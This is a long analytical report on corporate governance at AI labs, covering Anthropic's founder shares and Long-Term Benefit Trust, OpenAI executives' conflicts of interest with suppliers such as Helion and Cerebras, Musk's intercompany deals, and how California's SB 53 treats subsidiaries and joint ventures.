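The Class F share has no economic value, but the founders also own ordinary stock. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the filing, puts the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, each founder's stake is worth about $21 billion, and a delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost each of them about $1.1 billion.

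Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock. After they do, the same 5% fall would cost each of them a little over $200 million, and their charities would bear the rest of the loss. This weakens the selfish motive but leaves the charitable one in place, as at the OpenAI Foundation.

Giving away stock won't reduce the founders' control. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep the controlling vote. The donor's side also keeps the vote on some donated shares. Dario Amodei, for example, votes the stock of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

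Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The argument has some merit, because outside investors who bought in at $1.5 trillion would probably be less patient about safety than the founders are, and the Class F share keeps those investors from overruling the founders. But the founders whose judgement it protects are also large shareholders.

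### A majority with an empty seat

Anthropic's trust has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors, a majority, but it has rarely had four in office. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists three in early October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

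| Period in 2026 | Directors the trust elected | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | 3 | 3 |
| After Narasimhan joined on April 14 | 4 | 3 |
| After Kreps resigned in May, until at least October 7 | 3 | 3 |

The trust therefore had a working majority for a few weeks. With the board split three to three, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. His $21 billion of stock would probably not count as a conflict in a vote on whether to release a model, because all stockholders would share any gain.

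Even on a full board, if one of the trust's four directors agrees with management, management wins by four votes to three. The trust's directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the trust. The bar on owning stock applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Outside directors of listed companies commonly receive part of their pay in shares.

Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent, since both its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, are outsiders whom the trust elected.

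### Who can stop what

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, company staff wrote reports on what a model could do and how good its safeguards were. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. They had to share the reports and their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer also had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the officer, or to a director if the complaint was about the officer.

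Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan in October 2024. Kaplan is one of the seven founders in the LLC, so both people who made the decision had stakes now worth about $21 billion. The staff who wrote the reports probably had stock too, as startup employees usually do. None of this shows that anyone judged a model dishonestly, but everyone involved at that stage probably had a financial interest in the company.

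The 2025 policy called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a report without checking whether it was correct. The version that replaced it in February 2026 relies on regular risk reports, which outsiders must review in some circumstances. METR has already questioned the methodology behind Anthropic's risk reporting (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

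The table shows the trust's position on the main decisions. The first two rows follow the 2025 policy, and the next two follow the charter as it stood just before the company went public.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the trust can do directly | Could it succeed by replacing directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Read the reports and give advice | Yes, if a majority of the board orders a delay |
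| Changing the safety framework | The board | Give its views beforehand | Yes |
| Transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else | The company | Receive advance notice | Yes, if there is time |
| Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock | Large majorities of several classes of shareholder, plus the trust | Refuse | It wouldn't need to |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together | Nothing known | Probably not |

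*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German edition of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust can clearly block attempts to convert its own share, but for most other decisions it has to act through the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the filing that refers the release of a dangerous model to the board.

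Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's trustees cannot block a model release themselves. Suppose they read a report on Monday about a model due out on Friday and conclude that it is too dangerous. They can tell the chief executive. If he disagrees, they can ask their directors to call a meeting and order a delay. If one of their four directors refuses, the trustees can remove him, but that leaves a board of three of their directors and three others, with the chief executive holding the casting vote. They would have to find, elect and brief a replacement by Friday.

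This may make the trust look weaker than it is. A chief executive who knows that the trustees choose most of the people who can dismiss him has a reason to listen to the trustees day to day. Their power can therefore influence him for years without being used. It is much better suited to slow decisions than to urgent ones. One such slow decision is whether to keep a chief executive who repeatedly ignores warnings.

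### Who can change the trust

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's original account, describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust was an experiment, so it is reasonable to want a way out if it goes badly, but Anthropic didn't publish the size of the supermajority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

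The trust's terms were still largely secret on October 22, 2026, but the public filing four days later answered some questions about them. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the full filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Non-founder employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on a limited set of matters and no economic rights.

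The founders therefore can't remove this check on themselves without help. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI, but employees are an odd group to protect the trust from commercial pressure, because their savings are likely to depend on the share price. They would have a formal vote, and they could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### The dropped commitment to pause

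From 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026, the company removed the commitments that required it to pause even if its competitors did not. This change is about as good a test of the trust as the public record offers, because the commitments could have become very expensive to keep, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally proposed changes to the policy, had a financial interest in loosening it.

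A serious argument for the change is that if one careful lab stops while the others carry on, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. Anthropic has stuck to this position. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company won't slow down alone and thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The founders could sincerely believe this and also benefit from it, so it would help to know what somebody without shares thought.

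Under the 2025 rules, a change to the policy required the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. Narasimhan did not join the board until April, so in February the trust's directors could at best have tied the vote. If the chief executive already had a casting vote, he could then have used it to approve the change. The trustees could have objected in private or in public, or tried to fill the remaining seat with an opponent of the change.

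Neither the trust nor Anthropic appears to have published what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with the change after a long argument or disliked it and judged that they couldn't win.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the share sale, examines who or what could now delay Anthropic's next training run. It considers the company's own policy, its customers, the firms that finance its computing, its public shareholders and the trust, and treats all but the trust as either no longer effective or never effective. If that is right, the ability to delay training depends heavily on the trust, whose main power is to choose directors.

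### Are disinterested trustees a stronger check?

Anthropic's arrangement handles conflicts of interest better than OpenAI's. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no members on the company's board and would lose nothing if a delay cut the share price. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a separate Public Benefit Fund for charitable and similar purposes, and those shares ordinarily have no vote. As long as the trustees don't come to depend on that fund, they can recommend an expensive delay without giving up money they had hoped to spend on good causes.

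Research on auditors suggests that separating oversight from ownership matters even for honest people, but also that it may not be enough. Trustees who spend years working with likeable, serious founders may come to share their views even without owning shares.

The trust may also lack safety expertise. Anthropic describes its trustees as having experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four in office in October is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Bernanke would presumably be very good at noticing when a chief executive avoids a question, but he might be less able to tell whether a test measured the right thing. OpenAI's committee has two AI safety researchers and can halt a release, though it lacks some of the trust's strengths.

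Expertise would matter less if the trustees had their own sources of information, but they depend heavily on what the company sends them. *The Filing*, on the pseudonymous blog thesythesis.ai, says the trust has the right to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. That right would help a good deal, but it needs confirmation from a better source, and it is useful only if the trustees already suspect a problem.

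There is also very little public evidence of the trust acting. It has elected directors and replaced its own members, but it is not known to have removed a director, delayed a model or publicly disagreed with the company. There is little evidence of OpenAI's committee acting either, but its chair has at least testified to two requests for delay. Anthropic's trustees may have won similar arguments in private, but outsiders can't confirm it.

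The founders combine roles that the trust was supposed to keep separate. Dario Amodei is chief executive, a director, a large shareholder and a member of the group that controls the Class F vote. Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board that supervises both her and her brother. The trustees hold none of these roles, but the people they supervise can outvote everyone else on most shareholder matters and, with the employees, can overrule the trust.

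The balance will change if most of the founders leave. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the LLC. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to end up running the company. That could be decades away, and Anthropic expects AI to become far more powerful well before then.

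## What happens when a lab buys from companies its leaders or investors own?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns stakes in companies that OpenAI deals with but holds no direct equity in OpenAI. This makes the conflict of interest worse, because he would lose nothing if OpenAI overpaid one of those companies. It also means he has less to lose financially from a delayed model than Anthropic's founders do.

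### The nine companies

Much of what is known about these stakes came out in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports what his stakes were worth at the end of 2025: $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company; $633 million in Stripe, a payments company; and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. Altman had already sold his shares in a fourth company, Reddit.

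A company's presence on this list isn't evidence of a bad deal. Altman used to run Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and he has backed so many companies that OpenAI would struggle to avoid them all. Stripe handles payments for much of the software industry, so OpenAI might well use it even if someone else were in charge.

OpenAI has sometimes been fairly open about these overlaps. When it bought Software Applications, another company on the list, in October 2025, it disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had a passive investment there. It also said that two other executives had led the purchase and that independent board committees had approved it. The disclosure covered most of what an outsider would want to know, except the price.

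### Cerebras

Cerebras makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and OpenAI has agreed to buy computing capacity from it through 2030. Reuters describes a $10 billion deal, while MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1* puts the value at more than $20 billion. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant for about 33.4 million Cerebras shares.

Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own Cerebras stock, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which treats the contract as part of a pattern of self-dealing. But Altman's stake was probably too small to have decided which chips OpenAI bought. It was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational Chinese article, claims that it rose more than sixfold in the next six months. A sixfold rise would have made him $16 million, or 0.4% of the $4 billion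 that Forbes estimates he is worth.

Brockman's incentives are harder to assess. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* reports that he owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. But he owns nearly $30 billion of OpenAI, or about 3.5% at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. He would profit from an overpayment only if he owned a larger share of Cerebras than of OpenAI. That seems unlikely for an individual investor, though the size of his Cerebras stake isn't publicly clear.

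OpenAI's warrant for Cerebras shares also reduces what OpenAI loses by overpaying Cerebras. If the warrant gave OpenAI 10% of Cerebras, for example, OpenAI would recover $10 million of every $100 million it overpaid. Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg, in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, count OpenAI among those who stood to gain when Cerebras sold shares to the public. OpenAI therefore had some reason to want Cerebras to do well, regardless of what its executives owned.

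New ties can form during a share offering. Cerebras (2026) told investors that it had reserved up to 5% of its offering for people its management chose, who might include business contacts, friends and family. Companies often do this, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI received these shares. A lab's conflict-of-interest policy should still cover such allocations.

It isn't publicly clear who approved the Cerebras contract for OpenAI, or whether Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision. Brockman would be a poor choice to decide in Altman's place, because Altman once gave him a percentage of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's own investments. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, warned in an email at the time that this could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't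 know I would say it quite like that."

### Helion

Altman's stake in Helion is a much more serious conflict. Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Investors had valued it at $5.4 billion, so Altman's $1.7 billion stake was about 31% of the company, and he would have gained about 31 cents of every dollar OpenAI overpaid. His position is almost the same as that of Ines Harrow, the invented director who owned 30% of a power company.

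Altman was friends with Helion's founders. He first invested in 2015, put in another $375 million in 2021, and chaired its board. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and, by his own testimony, vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed an agreement on future electricity in 2024. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, when the companies were discussing a larger agreement.

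He had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation.

Suppose Helion was really worth $5.4 billion. At the proposed price, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of the company, a stake worth $84 million even counting the new cash. OpenAI would therefore have overpaid by about $416 million, and Altman's share of the overpayment would have been roughly $130 million. His gain on paper would have been far larger, because a $35 billion valuation would have raised his $1.7 billion stake to nearly $11 billion. He could not have sold it all at that price, but a high valuation makes it easier for a company to raise money and for its owners to borrow.

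The old valuation may have been too low. Wallstreetcn, citing the Journal, reports that the investment firm Thrive Capital put money into Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI would still have overpaid by about $270 million. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, so its view of Helion's worth isn't entirely independent either.

OpenAI does not seem to have made the investment, and Wallstreetcn attributes this to protests inside the company. The Committee quotes the Journal's report that some employees avoided a chat channel about the deal because they worried their comments "might wind up in court".

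### Was the 2024 agreement fair?

The 2024 electricity agreement is better suited to a legal test because the companies signed it. The table applies the questions a Delaware judge would ask about fair dealing and fair price.

| Question | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did Altman have a material interest? | Yes. He was Helion's chairman and a very large shareholder. | His exact share in 2024 |
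| Who started it? | Altman raised the idea with OpenAI's board and recommended it. | Whether anyone at OpenAI had suggested it independently |
| Who negotiated and approved it? | Altman says he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. | Who did, and what they knew about his stake |
| Was the price fair? | Helion had no plant producing power for sale. | The price, the quantity, and any competing offers |

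OpenAI's business was a limited liability company at the time, so Delaware's new safe harbours for corporations might not have covered the agreement directly. But under the same principles, approval by informed directors with no stake in Helion would probably protect the agreement. Altman had one vote on the board and no controlling shareholding, so a judge would be unlikely to apply the strictest standard of review.

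A board may not be informed enough to judge these conflicts. According to the Journal's reporting, OpenAI's board asked Altman to leave in 2023 partly because it knew so little about his investments that it couldn't tell how he might benefit from the company's deals. The directors who took over set up an audit committee to review such conflicts. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of that committee's work, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined the Helion agreement, or how closely.

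Altman's recusal also came late. He stayed out of the signing, but the directors and staff who took over already knew that their chief executive thought Helion was a good deal. He was more involved in the Reddit case. OpenAI signed a content partnership with Reddit in May 2024. Two months earlier, on Reddit's first day of trading, Altman's holdings in the company were worth over $600 million. Molo told him he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks. Altman answered that other people had been in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. He called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", though many people would use "recusal" only for someone who had left the room.

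The price of fusion power is close to unknowable because nobody sells any. Wallstreetcn describes OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion as non-binding. If so, OpenAI may have paid nothing and could hardly have overpaid. Helion would still have benefited from being able to tell investors that OpenAI wanted its electricity. None of the legal tests is very good at catching a deal that enriches an insider at no cost to the company. In Altman's defence, Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to buy power from Helion, so OpenAI wasn't alone in taking the technology seriously.

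### Directors who run OpenAI's customers

Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI boards and is also chief executive of Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service. *OpenAI Report Card* says Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". It doesn't give the partnership's terms, say whether Taylor recused himself, or show any harm to OpenAI. Taylor has a conflict of interest because Sierra would benefit if OpenAI offered it low prices or early access to new models, and he leads the board that supervises the people who could arrange this.

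Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI directors David Vélez and Robin Vince run financial companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Their interest as buyers is the opposite of Altman's in Helion, because they would like OpenAI to charge less. But OpenAI's fees are probably a minor expense for a bank, so Vélez and Vince would have little to gain from influencing the price. They may care more about when a model becomes available and whether it is reliable, and a bank has good reasons to want a model that doesn't misbehave.

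OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and three board committees to consist of independent directors. The board itself decides whether an outside relationship disqualifies a director from counting as independent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish which directors count as independent and by what standard. Doing so would take little effort and would show whether Taylor is one of them.

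### What the jury decided

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, mainly for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed the charity he funded. He asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's plans by 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).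 Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

OpenAI won, but the jurors never reached the merits, as Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) points out. Nobody ruled on whether Altman's deals were fair. A verdict on the merits might not have settled this either, because Musk's claims were about turning a charity into a business. His lawyers brought up Stripe, Cerebras and Helion during a cross-examination that Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes as an attack on Altman's credibility.

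The time limit that defeated Musk also wouldn't block a suit over newer deals. The Cerebras contract was less than six months old at the time of the trial, though OpenAI's own board would have the first say on whether to sue over it.

### Congress, the states and the SEC

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, ten days before the verdict. The Committee was looking into whether executives use charities' money to inflate the value of companies they own. It asked OpenAI to give a briefing on its audit committee and to hand over all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and related documents and messages, by May 22. The letter relies on press reports and makes no finding. There is no public sign of what OpenAI handed over, and no report or hearing on the subject seems to have followed by early December.

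Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings with particular care before the company sells shares to the public. In their letter, they accuse Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The states haven't had to prove this allegation. They have a direct interest because public employees' pension funds may end up owning the stock. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters.

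OpenAI then filed confidentially for an IPO in June, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. The public filing, which does not seem to have appeared yet, will need a section on recent deals with insiders. That section should cover Helion, because Altman's stake in the company was far above the SEC's 10% threshold. It might omit Cerebras if OpenAI's insiders together own less than 10% of that company. Investors could therefore learn little there about the Cerebras contract, one of OpenAI's largest involving a conflict of interest, although the contract is big enough that it should appear elsewhere in the filing.

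### Investors who are also suppliers

OpenAI spends far more with its own investors than with companies in which Altman holds stakes. The most quoted figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI’s Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* relays it, saying that about 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is largely the cost of running its models for customers, goes to related parties such as Microsoft. ChainCatcher (2026) puts the cost of revenue at $3.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026, so related parties received about $2.5 billion. Wallstreetcn reports that related parties receive 45% of OpenAI's total spending. All of these reports rely on The Information's account of a confidential draft filing, so they don't confirm one another.

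Leaked accounts show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its $34 billion in costs. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the accounts. OpenAI declined to comment on the figures.

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring in October 2025, and it owns all of its own cloud business. It would therefore come out ahead by about 73 cents for every dollar that OpenAI overpaid it for computing. Nobody has shown that OpenAI overpaid. ChatGPT might not have existed without Microsoft, because OpenAI needed an enormous amount of computing before it had the revenue to pay for it, and very few companies could supply that much. A supplier that owns shares in its customer also has a reason to wait longer for payment.

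When an investor also sells computing to a lab, an inflated price for the lab's shares and an inflated price for the computing can hide each other. Suppose the data-centre company Ostrey invests $5 billion in Pellworth, the invented lab, for shares that other investors would buy for $4 billion. In return, Pellworth agrees to pay Ostrey $1 billion more than the market price for computing. Neither company loses anything overall, but Ostrey's sales are inflated by $1 billion, and a newspaper will report a valuation for Pellworth that is 25% too high. Anyone who later relies on either figure, such as a pension fund, will be misled.

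OpenAI also receives money from its investors and other related parties. SoftBank, one of its largest investors, paid it $867 million in 2025. Wallstreetcn reports that related parties provided $758 million of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. These customers may simply want the product. OpenAI also paid for $488 million of computing with its own stock, according to the same article, so the real cost depends on the stock's value.

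In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised its "circular spending arrangements" and worried that they could endanger the wider economy. The more immediate problem for OpenAI itself may be dependence on its suppliers, because it has committed to buying so much that it can't easily switch suppliers or buy less. The Next Web puts its future purchase commitments, mostly for computing, at around $665 billion, about 50 times its 2025 revenue.

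Anthropic also buys from its investors. Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in it by late 2024, became its main supplier of cloud computing and training chips. Google owned 14% of the company but had no voting rights or board seat, according to court documents that The New York Times reported on in March 2025. That October, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. A month later, it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic.

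Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that the early partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google, required the labs to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Anthropic at least has several competing suppliers, so it can compare prices and turn to another if one becomes difficult. Amazon and Google also don't choose Anthropic's directors, so the people negotiating for Anthropic don't owe their positions to either company.

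### Musk's companies

Musk accused Altman of enriching himself, but Musk has arranged much larger deals between companies he runs. His AI lab, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. He has also led the social network X, the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla.

| Date | Deal | How the price was explained | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI took over X, paying in shares | Musk announced values of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X | Reuters reported that Musk did not ask investors for approval |
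| January 2026 | Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI | Tesla said it got the same terms as the other investors in that round | Tesla's board |
| February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI, paying in shares | The companies used values of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI | Musk's announcement did not mention an independent committee |

When one company buys another with shares, only the ratio between the two companies' valuations matters. SpaceX's offer gave xAI's owners 20% of the combined company. Reported valuations from shortly before the offer, about $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI, would have given them 22%, so by that measure the deal slightly favored SpaceX's shareholders.

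But Musk and his companies had helped set xAI's earlier valuation. It included X at a price Musk had announced himself, and the investors who supported it included Tesla and, from an earlier round, SpaceX. The price in each deal helped justify the price in the next. Outside investors also put in billions at similar prices, which does support the valuation, though some may have invested more because of Musk's record of rescuing his companies than because of xAI's business.

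Tesla's investment in xAI is the best documented because Tesla is a publicly listed company. In November 2025 its shareholders voted on an advisory proposal to make the investment. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Under Tesla's rules abstentions count as votes against, so the proposal failed. The vote wasn't binding, so the board was still entitled to invest, and it did so two months later. A vote of disinterested shareholders is supposed to be one of the better protections against a conflicted deal, but this result was unclear enough for the directors to interpret as they liked.

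A court has fully examined one of Musk's deals, Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity for about $2.6 billion in stock. Musk chaired SolarCity, a solar panel company, and his cousins ran it. Shareholders sued, and the judge applied the entire fairness standard. He found in 2022 that Musk had been more involved in the process than he should have been but that the price was fair, and Delaware's Supreme Court agreed the next year. Musk owned about 22% of each company, so he had almost nothing to gain from an overpayment itself. The plaintiffs argued that SolarCity was running out of money and that he wanted to save it.

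A repeat of that lawsuit would be difficult. Tesla and SpaceX have since moved their legal homes from Delaware to Texas, where a company can set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, for anyone suing on its behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3%. If Tesla is worth $1 trillion, that stake is worth $30 billion, and hardly anyone besides Musk and the largest fund managers owns that much.

In May 2026, a month before SpaceX went public, SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to check the accuracy and reliability of the company's financial information, Bloomberg Government reports. In June, SpaceX named the investor Roelof Botha to its board. Botha worked with Musk at PayPal, according to The Information, so he may not be the best person to bargain with Musk over the next merger.

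The Information reports that Musk's SpaceX now also rents computing to Anthropic and Google, and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic therefore depends on a competitor's owner for some of its computing. This is an ordinary commercial risk, not self-dealing, but it shows how few companies sell computing on this scale.

### Could these interests affect safety?

There is no direct public evidence that any of these stakes or contracts has changed a safety decision.

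Altman's most obvious conflict of interest over release dates, his stake in Helion, is weak. Helion becomes more valuable if AI companies need more electricity, so he has some reason to prefer larger models and faster growth. But delaying one model by three months would hardly affect Helion's value, because the company hasn't finished its first power plant. Brockman has a far stronger interest in release dates through his OpenAI shares, since a 5% fall in their value would cost him about $1.5 billion.

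Large purchase commitments are a more plausible problem because, like Pellworth's electricity contract, they make delay expensive. The lab would face this pressure not to delay even if no insider owned shares in the suppliers. An insider's stake makes the pressure worse only if it leads the lab to commit to buying more than it needs, and outsiders would need the lab's internal forecasts to tell whether that had happened.

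Common ownership removes a possible check at Musk's companies. In January 2026, X users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. Because xAI owned X, no separate platform could threaten to drop the chatbot until xAI fixed it. Poor safeguards might have allowed the same images under any owner, and regulators and the public applied considerable pressure anyway.

The clearest case of an investor-supplier affecting a lab's oversight is still from November 2023. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them. Fan and Nguyen quote the letter's claim that Microsoft had promised positions for everyone, which made the threat much more convincing. The board had complained about Altman's candour, not about a dangerous model, so this wasn't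 a safety decision in the narrow sense. But the board was supposed to stop OpenAI if necessary, and OpenAI's biggest supplier had made it easy for the staff to leave. An overseer who wants to block a profitable model today has to consider whether an investor might do the same.

The employees who stayed out of the Helion chat channel may be a smaller example of the same problem. They seem to have doubted a deal their chief executive wanted, and they kept those doubts out of writing. This isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI's safety staff do the same, but if they did, the part-time directors on the Safety and Security Committee would probably be the last to find out.

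## Do a lab's safety rules cover its subsidiaries, joint ventures and spinoffs?

A lab's safety rules usually cover only the companies it controls, and some don't cover even those. A lab could therefore pass a model to a partner or sister company with weaker rules. Ownership also matters for testing, because labs have begun to buy, or buy stakes in, firms that evaluate models.

### What counts as control

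The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on the most capable AI models, uses the usual definition of "affiliate", which depends on control, but doesn't define "control". Section 79875 of the California Health and Safety Code contains two common tests for control. One is whether someone has the power to direct an entity's management and policies, and the other is whether they hold more than 50% of the votes. That section doesn't govern SB 53, but a court might borrow from definitions like it.

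The two tests can produce different results. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, while the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder decisions, so either is arguably the controller. Even a minority shareholder can have enough power to count as one. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk, with about 22% of Tesla's shares, controlled the company, at least when the board negotiated his pay. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the remedy in the case.

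Control matters under SB 53 because the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose Pellworth, the invented lab, had revenue of $8 billion last year. Suppose also that four smaller companies had revenue of $40 million each, and that each has trained a model above the computing threshold.

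| Company | Does Pellworth control it? | Revenue that counts | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary in which Pellworth has 60% of the votes | Yes | $8.04 billion or more | Yes |
| A joint venture that Pellworth and a drug company own equally | Unclear, since each owner can block the other | $40 million, or over $8 billion | Depends on the answer |
| A startup in which Pellworth owns 20% and has no board seat | Probably not | $40 million | No |
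| A company that former Pellworth staff founded | No | $40 million | No |

A model from a company with low revenue can still be harmful, and investors have given some AI startups billions of dollars before they had much to sell. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and OpenAI had no say in how they used the expertise they took with them. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or summarise their risk assessments.

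### Who has to follow the rules

A parent company's safety framework does not automatically cover its affiliates. SB 53 puts the duties on whoever trained the model or initiated its training, and each large developer chooses its own risk thresholds. A strict framework at Pellworth and a lax one at its subsidiary could both be legal.

The law is less clear when a lab shares a finished model. Suppose Pellworth trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and gives a copy to the joint venture, which adapts it for drug research using another 10^24. The venture probably isn't a frontier developer, because it did only a tiny part of the training, although the rule for counting operations could be read differently. It may therefore have no duties under SB 53, even if it later weakens the model's safeguards.

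Under SB 53, Pellworth would have to publish a report on the model if the handover counted as "deploying" it, which means making it available to a third party. The law doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether a subsidiary is one. Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. If the handover is only internal use, Pellworth would cover it in confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

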